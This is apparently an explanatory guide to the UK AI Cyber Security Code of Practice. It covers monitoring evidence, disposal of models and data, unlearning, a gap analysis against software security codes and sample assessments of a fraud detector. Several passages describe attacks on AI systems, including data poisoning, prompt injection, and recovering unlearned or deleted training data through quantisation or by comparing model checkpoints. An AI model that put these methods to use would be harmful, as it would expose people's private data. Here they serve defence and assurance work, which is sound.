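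AI flaws don't always reproduce. If an attack works one time in ten, a single attempt to confirm it will usually fail, but 20 attempts give an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. In its policy, the council should ask for the exact file, the date and the number of attempts, and staff shouldn't close a report after one failed try. The council also shouldn't promise to fix every flaw. For prompt injection, it can promise only to reduce the harm or to explain why it accepts the risk.

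### Evidence for monitoring and recovery

With the organisation's agreement, an assessor could plant a harmless attack in the live system and time how long someone takes to respond. They could then ask staff to restore the version from six months ago on a test machine.

| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Recovery steps for poisoning, injection and a compromised provider | A plan that covers only fires and failed servers |
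| 5.3.1 | A timed restoration of a model, prompt and data that were tested together | Three months of backups and no older ones |
| 6.4 | A public policy that names AI flaws, with response times for past reports | An unread mailbox |
| 6.5 | Results of a practice incident, with the changes that followed | A backup model that has never handled a request |
| 10.3 | Contract terms on support, and a way to trace affected decisions | A plan that ends when the service is running again |
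| 12.1 | A log that reconstructs one tool action from request to result | Timestamps with no record of what the system did |
| 12.2 | Alarm counts, the share that were real and the time to review them | Thousands of unread alerts |
| 12.3 | Probe results on ordinary traffic, or a reason why monitoring isn't possible | A catch rate with no false alarm rate |
| 12.4 | Regular results on a fixed test set, compared with those from launch | Comparisons only with the previous week |

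## Disposing of models and data

When the fraud company replaces its detector, it will have years of saved versions, training data and logs to deal with. None of the draft code's twelve principles covered this stage. During the consultation, DSIT asked whether anything was missing, and half of the 100 who answered said yes. Many of them wanted rules on ethics, bias or safety, which DSIT rejected as out of scope. Fewer asked for requirements on the end of a system's life, but DSIT accepted that suggestion and added Principle 13, partly to align with international work such as the OECD's definition of the AI life cycle, which can include end of life. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* already had a part on decommissioning.

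### Transferring a model without destroying it

Provision 13.1 requires a Developer or System Operator that decides to transfer or share ownership of training data or a model to involve Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, a company selling a model would have to destroy it, so the buyer would not receive it. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025) kept this sentence, though it tidied the wording of the next one.

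The most sensible reading is that the organisation securely transfers only what was agreed, then deletes every copy it no longer has a right or reason to keep. The UK government's implementation guide supports this, as its examples refer to "securely transferring or deleting" data. If two organisations share ownership, both can keep a copy.

According to DSIT, the aim is to stop security issues passing from one AI system to another. Under the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, as summarised in Information Age's *NCSC releases guidelines for secure AI development*, plans for decommissioning should likewise reduce the risks to similar systems in future. The organisation should therefore also check what it is passing on.

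Suppose the fraud company sells its detector to a bank. The Data Custodian first decides whether the bank may have the training data. The custodian also has to approve the transfer of the model, because it may allow membership inference even if the bank never receives the data. The company removes passwords and client names from the settings files, tells the bank about known weaknesses, and sends the model's hash separately from the model. If the training data is part of the sale, the company also removes any planted payments it has found, because the bank's next detector could otherwise learn the gang's secret feature. Once the bank confirms that the hash matches and the model runs, the company deletes its own copies, unless the contract lets it keep them.

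### Retiring a system

Under provision 13.2, an organisation that decommissions a model or system must involve Data Custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision doesn't define "applicable" or mention model weights, although the principle's title covers models and the guide's fraud example includes deleting the weights. An organisation should delete the weights by default and have the custodian record the reason for any exception.

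NCSC's *Decommissioning assets* gives a general procedure for retiring data, software and hardware. Adapted to AI, it might have seven steps:

1. List every copy. The inventory is the starting point, but a scan may find others. The list should cover weights, checkpoints, fine-tuned variants, caches, embeddings, logs, backups, suppliers' copies and keys, as well as test systems that nobody will need any more.
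2. Have the Data Custodian decide what to delete, what to keep and for how long.
3. Start the replacement and check that it works before deleting anything permanently. Keep a way back to the old system for a fixed period.
4. Stop the jobs that make new copies, such as monthly retraining.
5. Ask suppliers to delete their copies, and revoke the access keys afterwards. In the reverse order, the organisation may lock itself out of the account it needs for the request.
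6. Erase the data by a method that suits the storage.
7. Verify the result, keep the proof and update the inventory.

For a chatbot, the guide lists conversation logs, prompts and settings for disposal, and says Data Custodians should verify that the provider has deleted the fine-tuning data. The council also has to delete its retrieval store, because someone may be able to reconstruct text from the embeddings. The council can't inspect the provider's servers, so it needs a deletion clause in the contract and written confirmation. ICO's *Disposal and deletion* calls for contracts with every outside company that disposes of personal information. A commercial model provider holds its customers' data on its own servers. The guide says it should warn customers first and delete their uploads when the notice period ends.

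### Overwriting, destroying keys and destroying disks

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, so recovery software may still find the contents. For secure erasure, the guide cites a 2014 edition of advice from NIST, the US standards institute. Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) replaced that edition in September. According to NIST's announcement, the new edition leaves most technical detail to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, but gives more guidance on destroying encryption keys. Its July 2025 draft describes three levels of erasure, called clear, purge and destroy.

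Clearing usually means overwriting all the storage a user can reach. It protects against simple recovery tools, but flash drives have spare areas that ordinary commands can't reach. In NIST's example, a user can reach only 900 GB of a drive's 1,024 GB of physical storage, so overwriting could miss 12% of the drive. NIST advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times and recommends a stronger method instead.

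Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but normally leaves the drive usable. One way is to use the drive's built-in erase command. Another is cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data, leaving the data on the drive but unreadable. This can take a fraction of a second, however large the drive. It works only if the data was encrypted before it was stored and every copy of the key is gone, including backups.

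Destruction means burning, melting or otherwise breaking down the drive. NIST warns against relying on shredding or pulverising for anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that a fragment may still be readable.

The fraud company can't physically destroy a cloud provider's disks, so cryptographic erasure may be its only option there. It therefore has to encrypt its data, and choose who holds the keys, before it uploads anything. For its own drives, the NCSC's *Secure sanitisation and disposal of storage media* may be enough. Following that guidance is meant to prevent data recovery by commercial tools and forensic services, but not by a skilled, well-funded laboratory.

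### Why a model still remembers deleted data

Suppose the company destroys every copy of a customer's payment records but keeps the detector it trained on them. Training used those records to choose the questions in the decision trees and the scores at the ends of the branches. In a language model, each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights, which other examples also change. Neither model has a separate entry for the customer that someone could delete. Either model may still reveal that the customer was in the training set, and a language model may repeat the customer's words.

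The most reliable remedy is exact retraining, in which the Developer discards the model and trains a new one from scratch without the deleted records. The fraud company can do this overnight, but a commercial model provider might need months.

Training in shards reduces the work. The company could divide its customers into ten groups, train a separate detector on each and average their scores. When one customer's data has to go, the company retrains only that customer's detector, about a tenth of the work. The saving shrinks if requests arrive together. With *S* shards and *k* customers spread at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

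*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ).

With ten shards, ten requests would affect about 6.5 of them on average, and thirty would affect about 9.6. Each detector also learns from only a tenth of the known frauds, which may make it less accurate.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining the model from scratch. In one common form, the Developer trains the finished model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on other material to preserve its general ability. This takes much less computation than full retraining, but it may hide the information without removing it.

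### Recovering what a model has unlearned

Compressing a model can bring back information that unlearning had removed. Operators often quantise language models, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values so that the model needs less memory. *QUAIL* (2026) attributes the recovery to this rounding, which can erase the small changes unlearning made to the weights. Suppose the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8. Four bits allow 16 values, about 0.107 apart. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, both numbers round to 0.267, and the change disappears. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.006 apart, so the change survives.

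*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter language model, using three datasets. Compression to four bits brought back forgotten content even in models that had passed checks at full precision, while compression to eight bits did no harm. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression.

Some newer methods do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at four or eight bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results. After four-bit compression, the model's score for repeating supposedly forgotten news articles word for word rose by 4.69 points to 5.79, and its score for answering questions about them rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. On books, the word-for-word score barely changed and the question-answering score fell by 5.42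 points to 25.48. The paper describes the word-for-word scores as low, but the rise on news would matter if the articles were confidential.

A Developer should therefore test the compressed version that people will use. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) adds a relearning test, which compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the deleted data. Both get the same small amount of training on related material that doesn't contain the test answers. If the unlearned model recovers the answers consistently faster, it probably still held some of the deleted information. The final score after unlimited retraining would prove little on its own, because any model can learn the material with enough training.

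Even after exact retraining, an attacker may be able to recover deleted data if the old model still exists. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) describes an attack by someone who has the models from before and after the deletion. The attacker uses the differences between them to steer the new model towards the text the Developer removed. In some cases this doubled the success rate of data extraction. The attack also worked on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. A Developer who deletes someone's data therefore has a reason to delete the older checkpoints as well.

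### Backups, audit trails and preserved weights

That advice conflicts with keeping every old version of the detector so that the company can restore a known good state after slow poisoning. Investigators may also need the audit trail for years. The code has requirements or recommendations on each of these but no rule for choosing between them. The Ministry of Justice's *Data Destruction* says that organisations should also erase data from backups and archives, but allows "reasonable data lifecycle caveats".

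The best solution is to give each copy a purpose and an end date. Old detectors are useful for recovery while the service runs and for a short period after its replacement goes live. If a customer's data must be deleted sooner, the company should retrain the versions it still needs, leaving that data out, and delete the originals. It should keep logs until the financial rules and any open investigation allow deletion. The guide's fraud example involves deleting "all historical transaction data", but this should mean the detector's copies, because the company or its clients may have to keep the original payment records by law.

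Deleting data from backups is difficult because good backups are hard to alter. The company could encrypt each month's training data with a different key and store the keys separately from the backups. Destroying February's key would then make February's data unreadable in every backup without affecting the other months. The company also needs to keep a list of past deletions and repeat them after restoring any backup, since an old backup could contain records that were later deleted.

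An audit trail can often store a hash instead of the data. The hash of a whole training file reveals almost nothing about the people in it. The hash of a card number is much less safe, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched.

Some Developers keep retired models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Old models are useful for research, and some users are attached to them. Keeping the weights seems compatible with the letter of provision 13.2, which doesn't mention them. But a preserved model can still leak its training data, and a thief can still run it, so the Developer has to protect it as carefully as a live model, preferably in encrypted storage that no public service can reach. The Developer also needs a policy for when it has to delete data that the model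 was trained on.

The small open-access team cannot delete every copy of its released models, because other people have them. It can only delete training and test data, intermediate versions and "unreleased models", as the guide sets out. The team should leave its hub page up with a notice that support has ended, since an impostor might otherwise be able to take over the abandoned name.

### A disposal checklist for the fraud detector

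Suppose the company's replacement detector goes live on 1 March, and the company allows 90 days for a return to the old one.

| Asset | Owner | Action | Proof of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live model and monthly versions | Machine learning lead | Delete after 90 days | A scan finds no file with a registered hash |
| Checkpoints and experimental variants | Data science lead | Delete on 1 March | Scan results for shared storage and laptops |
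| Training and test data | Data Custodian | Destroy each month's key after 90 days | The key service's log, and a failed attempt to open a file |
| Cached payments and scores | Data engineer | Delete after 90 days | A search for a test customer finds nothing |
| Thresholds and other settings | Lead developer | Delete after 90 days, including old versions in the code repository | A search of a fresh copy of the repository |
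| Logs | Security lead | Delete when the legal period ends | A dated deletion report |
| Backups | IT operations | Let them expire, with their keys already destroyed | A failed attempt to restore the model |
| Copies at clients and the cloud provider | Contracts manager | Request deletion after 90 days | Written confirmation that names the files and dates |
| API keys and service accounts | IT operations | Revoke after suppliers confirm deletion | The system refuses each old key |
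| Training server's drives | IT operations | Purge before reuse, or destroy | A certificate with each serial number, the method and the name of the person who checked |

The hash scan finds only exact copies, so the company should also search for model file types and unusually large files. The Data Custodian should approve each row of the checklist and keep the finished copy.

### Evidence for disposal

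An assessor could pick an old version of the detector from the training records and have staff try to recover it from backups, laptops and suppliers. Erasure certificates alone aren't enough because, as NIST points out, they show that the organisation erased particular drives but not that it found every drive it needed to erase.

| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 13.1 | The custodian's approval, a list of what changed hands, and proof that the old owner deleted what it had no right to keep | The seller still has a working copy that the contract doesn't mention |
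| 13.2 | A completed checklist that matches the inventory, with reasons and end dates for everything kept | The service is off, but its keys still work and its training data is still in storage |

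## What the code adds to ordinary software security, and how to check that it is met

Suppose the fraud company already follows the UK government's code for software in general and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework when it adopts the AI code. Before giving anyone new work, it can compare the AI code's 72 provisions with what it already does, which is called a gap analysis.

DSIT's *Software Security Code of Practice* has 14 principles in four themes: secure design and development, the security of the build environment (where software is compiled and packaged), secure deployment and maintenance, and communication with customers. A Senior Responsible Owner, who must be one of the company's top leaders, has to gain assurance that the company meets the principles. The first principle is to follow an established secure development framework. NIST's framework, SP 800-218, is an obvious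 choice because DSIT drew on it. Its 19 practices are in four groups, which cover preparing the organisation, protecting software from tampering, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities.

The table starts from controls that the company already has.

| Existing control | Software code | What the AI code adds |
|---|---|---|
| List of software components | 1.2 | Models, datasets and prompts, with the links between them (5.1) |
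| Tests before release | 1.3 | Tests for leaks of training data (9.4) |
| Protected build environment | 2.1 | A rule on where training data may go (6.3) |
| Log of changes to the build environment | 2.2 | A log of changes to system prompts and model settings (8.3) |
| Vulnerability disclosure process | 3.2 | Nothing |
| Security updates and notices | 3.5 | Notice before a model changes (7.4) |
| A year's notice before support ends | 4.2 | Nothing, and no minimum period |
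| Information about serious incidents | 4.3 | Help for users during and after an incident (10.3) |

The software code is stricter than the AI code in two ways. It calls for at least a year's notice before software is retired, so if a model version counts as software, a provider that gives 60 days' or even six months' notice falls well short. It also makes a senior person accountable for following it, which the AI code doesn't, so the company should add AI to that person's responsibilities.

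The council and the small open-access team are within the scope of the AI code, and they may have to build controls that the fraud company already has. The council builds its chatbot for its own use, so only the software code's themes on design and the build environment fully apply to it. Open-source developers such as the open-access team aren't the software code's main audience, because they make no formal commitment to the people who use their work.

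### Restated, extended and new provisions

A provision is "restated" here if the company can meet it with a process it already runs for security, data protection or customer support. It is "extended" if the company must apply such a process to new assets or attacks, and "new" if ordinary software security has no close equivalent. A provision that combines old and new requirements takes the label of its main requirement.

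| Group | Provisions | Total | With "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated | 1.2.1, 2.5.1, 2.7, 3.1.1, 3.1.3, 3.3, 3.4, 4.4, 4.5, 5.4, 6.1, 6.3, 6.4, 6.6, 7.1, 8.1, 9.2, 9.3, 10.1, 10.2, 10.2.2, 10.3, 11.1, 11.1.1, 11.3, 12.1 | 26 | 16 |
| Extended | 1.1, 1.1.1, 1.2, 1.2.2, 2.1, 2.1.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 3.1, 3.1.2, 3.2, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.3.1, 5.4.1, 5.4.2, 6.2, 6.5, 7.2, 7.2.1, 7.2.2, 7.3, 7.4, 8.1.1, 8.1.2, 8.2, 8.2.1, 8.3, 9.1, 9.2.1, 10.2.1, 11.2, 12.2, 12.4, 13.1, 13.2 | 39 | 31 |
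| New | 2.5, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 9.4, 9.4.1, 12.3 | 7 | 2 |

Of the code's 72 provisions, 65 (90%) build on ordinary practice. Of the seven new ones, only 2.5 and 4.3 are requirements, and 4.3 applies only to organisations that rely on human oversight to control a risk. A company could therefore meet nearly every requirement in the code by extending procedures it already has.

### The doubtful cases

Recording where training data came from (8.2 and 8.2.1) could go in either group. A company can't track web pages in its ordinary component list, because they have no version number or supplier and a training set may contain billions of them. But the records serve the same purpose as they do for software, which is to let the company check whether it has an item that someone has reported as bad. The G7's bill of materials for AI already includes elements for datasets, which suggests that the ordinary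 practice can be extended to training data.

Managing a model's unused abilities (3.1.2) extends the standard practice of removing features a program doesn't need, which gives attackers fewer openings. A developer can't delete the ability to read images from a model's weights as they would delete an unused program, so they have to block images before they reach the model. Re-running evaluations on an acquired model (7.3) similarly extends the testing that careful companies already do on software they buy.

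Leaks through a model's outputs (9.4) are harder to fit into ordinary security practice. A conventional program returns a customer's record only if some code fetches it, so a developer can fix the leak by fixing the code. A language model can repeat a settlement letter it was trained on even when the code has no fault and the letter is no longer on any server. Finding such leaks requires planting records in the training data and running membership inference tests, which ordinary security testers don't usually do.

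The same goes for unintended influence (9.4.1). When an investigator marks alerts as false in the course of their job, the next detector may learn from those labels to ignore a gang. A check on user permissions would not reveal the problem, because every action was authorised.

Provision 12.3, on monitoring a system's internal state, adds to ordinary software security because nobody chose the meaning of a language model's activations, and a Developer has to train a probe to interpret them. Engineers also monitor the internal state of ordinary programs, but they know what each variable holds because they named it.

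Human oversight (provision 4.3) is the least clearly new of these duties, because banks have long required a second person to approve large payments and software teams review one another's code. However, neither baseline requires a company to build and verify technical measures that help people catch a working system's mistakes, so the provision is new to software security.

Provision 2.5 is new because people who use a model may be able to extract some of the data it was trained on. An ordinary program doesn't contain the records its developers tested it on.

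Provision 6.3 restates the standard practice of keeping environments separate. But software teams normally keep real customer data in production and out of development, and the provision's rule for non-public training data is nearly the reverse, so the company will have to amend its data policy.

Counting 3.1.2, 7.3, 8.2 and 8.2.1 as new would give 11 new provisions, five of them requirements, but would not change the overall picture much.

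### How NIST extended its own framework

In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, which extends its framework to generative AI and to dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Most of it adds advice about AI to the framework's existing tasks. The main exception is a new practice for training and test data, which covers looking for signs of poisoning, recording provenance and including adversarial examples. The best argument for counting 8.2 and 8.2.1 as new is that NIST needed to add a practice for this.

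NIST's extension is more specific than the code about poisoning, since provision 5.4.1 requires only "checks and sanitisation". But it covers less of a system's life, because NIST wrote it for people who build models or build them into other software, and left out deployment and operation. A commercial model provider that follows it has done much of the work for Principles 5, 8 and 9 but still has to notify users, monitor the live service and handle disposal. The fraud company's decision trees aren't generative, so they fall outside the extension's stated subject, though its advice on checking training data suits them well.

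Official mappings between standards could save the company some of this work. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has mapped its standard to NIST's AI Cyber Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines. The NCSC's slide deck *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists gap analysis and mappings as future research projects.

### Whether the code is general advice under a new name

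The counts above support the view that the code is mostly general security advice with "AI" added. The October attack on LiteLLM and the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models also support it, since ordinary access control would probably have prevented both. A separate code also means that companies have to answer similar questions twice. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* reports that participants in a discussion of the code stressed harmonising it with NIST's and ETSI's work to avoid duplication.

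AI systems have different assets from traditional software and fail in different ways. ETSI (2026) made this argument when it announced the European Standard, calling AI a distinct challenge that traditional software had not posed. The gang that poisons the fraud detector, for example, exploits no bug, gets no unauthorised access and tampers with no component. A company could fully follow both software baselines and still train its next detector on the gang's payments.

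The sceptics are right that processes such as threat modelling are old, but they draw the wrong conclusion, because a threat model that leaves out poisoning won't protect the detector. The fraud company would do better to amend its existing procedures than to set up a separate AI security programme with its own inventory and incident plan. It will probably need new skills only for the seven new provisions.

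### What the code leaves out

The most serious omission is prompt injection, which ETSI didn't add to the provisions of the European Standard either. An assessor can still raise it under provision 3.1, because an analysis of the threats to a chatbot would be incomplete without it.

The code covers agents with a rule about permissions (2.6) and general recommendations about oversight. It doesn't specifically address giving an agent its own identity, what one agent may accept from another, or memory that carries a planted instruction from one task into the next. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 and the five countries' joint guidance fill part of this gap, mainly on identities and permissions. Standards for testing agents are further off. In December 2025, a study group at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notified other standards bodies of a new work item on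 evaluating the security of AI agents.

The code also has little on the machines that run models. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) describes TS 104 033, a specification that sets a security baseline for platforms used to train or run models. The commercial model provider should look at the specification, but the council can leave it to its supplier.

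An organisation can follow the code without ever telling an authority or another company about an attack, though that may change. ETSI's *TC SAI*, the web page of the committee behind the standard, lists two documents on a common format for reporting AI incidents. On 19 October 2026, the UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

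None of this newer material is part of the code, so an assessor can't fail a company for ignoring it. But a company that runs agents could cite the NCSC's advice in its threat model and use it to show how it meets 2.2 and 2.6.

### No official way to check

Two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same company, because the implementation guide has no method for judging conformity and words such as "regularly" can be interpreted in different ways. A company can remove some of the doubt by writing down its own interval and the reason for it. The assessor can then check whether the company kept to the interval, and has to judge only whether the reason is good.

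ETSI plans a specification for this purpose, TS 104 216, titled "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)". The European Standard of December 2025 describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions. The standard uses the present tense, but ETSI was still developing the specification in January 2026, according to the techUK article that WiredGov republished, and there is no sign that ETSI has published it since. Nobody outside the drafting group can therefore say what it will require. Companies won't have to use it even when it appears, because ETSI lists it among references that "are not required for conformance".

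A related ETSI specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), sets out a general method for automated, repeated checks, mainly to support companies' duties under the EU's AI Act. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that an audit at one point in time is no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. The fraud company, which retrains every month, could use such checks to test whether the live model's hash matches the approved one, for example, but software can't decide whether a control is proportionate.

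There is also no sign of a certificate for the AI code. The nearest schemes cover other things:

- BSI, the UK's national standards body, launched three assurance schemes in October 2026. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, lists their subjects as high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management.
- Companies can get certificates for two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. These help to show that a company has the right processes, but not that its chatbot can survive a malicious PDF.
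- DSIT provides a self-assessment form for the software code and, in January 2026, was working on a certification scheme for it.

The government has tried to encourage a wider market for AI assurance. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out possible interventions, although the government website now labels it as published under the 2024 to 2026 Labour government. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports on a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. For now, a buyer who sees "certified to the UK AI code" on a supplier's website should ask who issued the certificate and how they tested the system.

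### Assessing four provisions

The method used in the software code's self-assessment form also works for AI. This method, the NCSC's Principles Based Assurance, breaks each principle into claims that would be true if a company fully achieved it. The company then supplies evidence for each claim in whatever format suits it. The example below applies the method to the fraud company, using invented findings.

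Provision 8.1.2, on hashes, is the easiest to assess, though it still leaves room for dispute. The claim is that every model component the company has sent to a client has a matching published hash. The company made 12 releases in the past year with four files each, so the assessor can recalculate all 48 hashes in a few minutes. Forty-seven match, and the remaining file, which holds the alarm thresholds, has no published hash. The company argues that a settings file isn't a "model component", a term the code doesn't define. The assessor decides that it is, because changing the thresholds changes which payments the detector stops.

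For 3.1, the assessor can quickly confirm that the company has a threat model, that it describes the live system, and that it covers data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. But a company could pass that check with one sentence on each attack, so the assessor traces poisoning from the threat model to the cap on training examples per account, and then to the records that the cap removed at the last retraining. This evidence is convincing, so the company meets the requirement. However, it misses the recommendation on regular reviews, because its own policy calls for one every quarter and the last was seven months ago.

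Provision 5.4.2 depends on the word "proportionate". The assessor can establish that two people must approve access to the detector's file, but not whether that is the right amount of protection. A rough calculation helps. Suppose the detector prevents £20 million of fraud a year, a thief with a copy could get past it often enough to undo 5% of that, and the chance of a theft without the second approval is 10% a year. The expected loss is

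0.10 × 0.05 × £20,000,000 = £100,000 a year.

If the second approval costs £60,000 a year in staff time and prevents nearly all thefts, it is worth having. An assessor who put the chance of theft at 5% would calculate an expected loss of £50,000 and might call the same control excessive. The calculation shows that the two assessors disagree about the likelihood of theft, not security practice, though it won't settle that disagreement.

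Provision 2.2 is the hardest to check. No detector withstands every attack, so the assessor tests the company's claims about what an attacker can't achieve. The company claims that a thief who fools the detector completely can still spend no more than £1,000 on one card in two days. On a test system, the assessor makes the detector score every payment as honest and tries to spend £3,000. The cap works, and a payment with no country code goes to a person, as it should. Then the assessor switches the detector off. The fallback rules should approve only payments up to £50, but a £400 payment goes through because somebody changed a setting during an outage and never changed it back.

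| Provision | Checked as fact | Left to judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1.2 | Whether each file has a matching hash | What counts as a model component | Not met, one hash missing |
| 3.1 | The threat model's date and coverage, and the trail from one threat to its control | Whether the analysis is thorough enough | Requirement met, reviews overdue |
| 5.4.2 | Which controls protect the file | Whether they are proportionate | Met, with the estimate on record |
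| 2.2 | What happens when the detector is wrong, confused or offline | Whether a loss of £1,000 per card is acceptable | Not met until the fallback works |

The assessor shouldn't turn these results into a percentage, because that would count the missing hash and the faulty fallback equally. The company can create the hash in a minute, while the fallback could let through thousands of stolen cards. An honest public statement would be more useful to customers than a badge. It might read: "In November 2026, an outside assessor checked version 31 of our fraud detector against the UK code of January 2025. We don't yet meet provisions 2.2 and 8.1.2 and expect to fix both by 15 January. Provision 8.2 doesn't apply, because we don't train on public data."

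### What a small team can show

DSIT said after the consultation that it wrote the implementation guide with small and medium-sized organisations particularly in mind. An assessor who expects committee minutes from a team of four will fail the team unfairly or push it into writing documents that nobody reads.

| Provision | Small open-access team | Commercial model provider |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1.2 | Hashes on the hub and the team's website, checked by hand | A signed list of hashes that the release software produces |
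| 3.1 | A diagram and eight threats on a wiki page, with its edit history | A threat model for each product, a risk register and records of who accepted what |
| 5.4.2 | A note that the released weights are public, and access controls for the confidential contracts in the training data | Controls matched to named types of attacker, with results from an outside test |
| 2.2 | Results of volunteers' attacks, and published advice on safeguards for people who run the model | Results from specialist testers, and tests of the safeguards in the live service |

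If the team has few records, the assessor can watch it work. Spending ten minutes watching someone restore the previous model gives better evidence than reading a recovery policy. The team can also ask a member of another open-source project to check its answers, which costs little money and catches errors people overlook in their own work.

A team's size affects the form and amount of evidence, and for a provision like 5.4.2 it can affect how much protection is reasonable. But if the hash on a small team's website doesn't match the file on the hub, the team has failed 8.1.2 just as a large company would, and its users have the same reason not to load the file.
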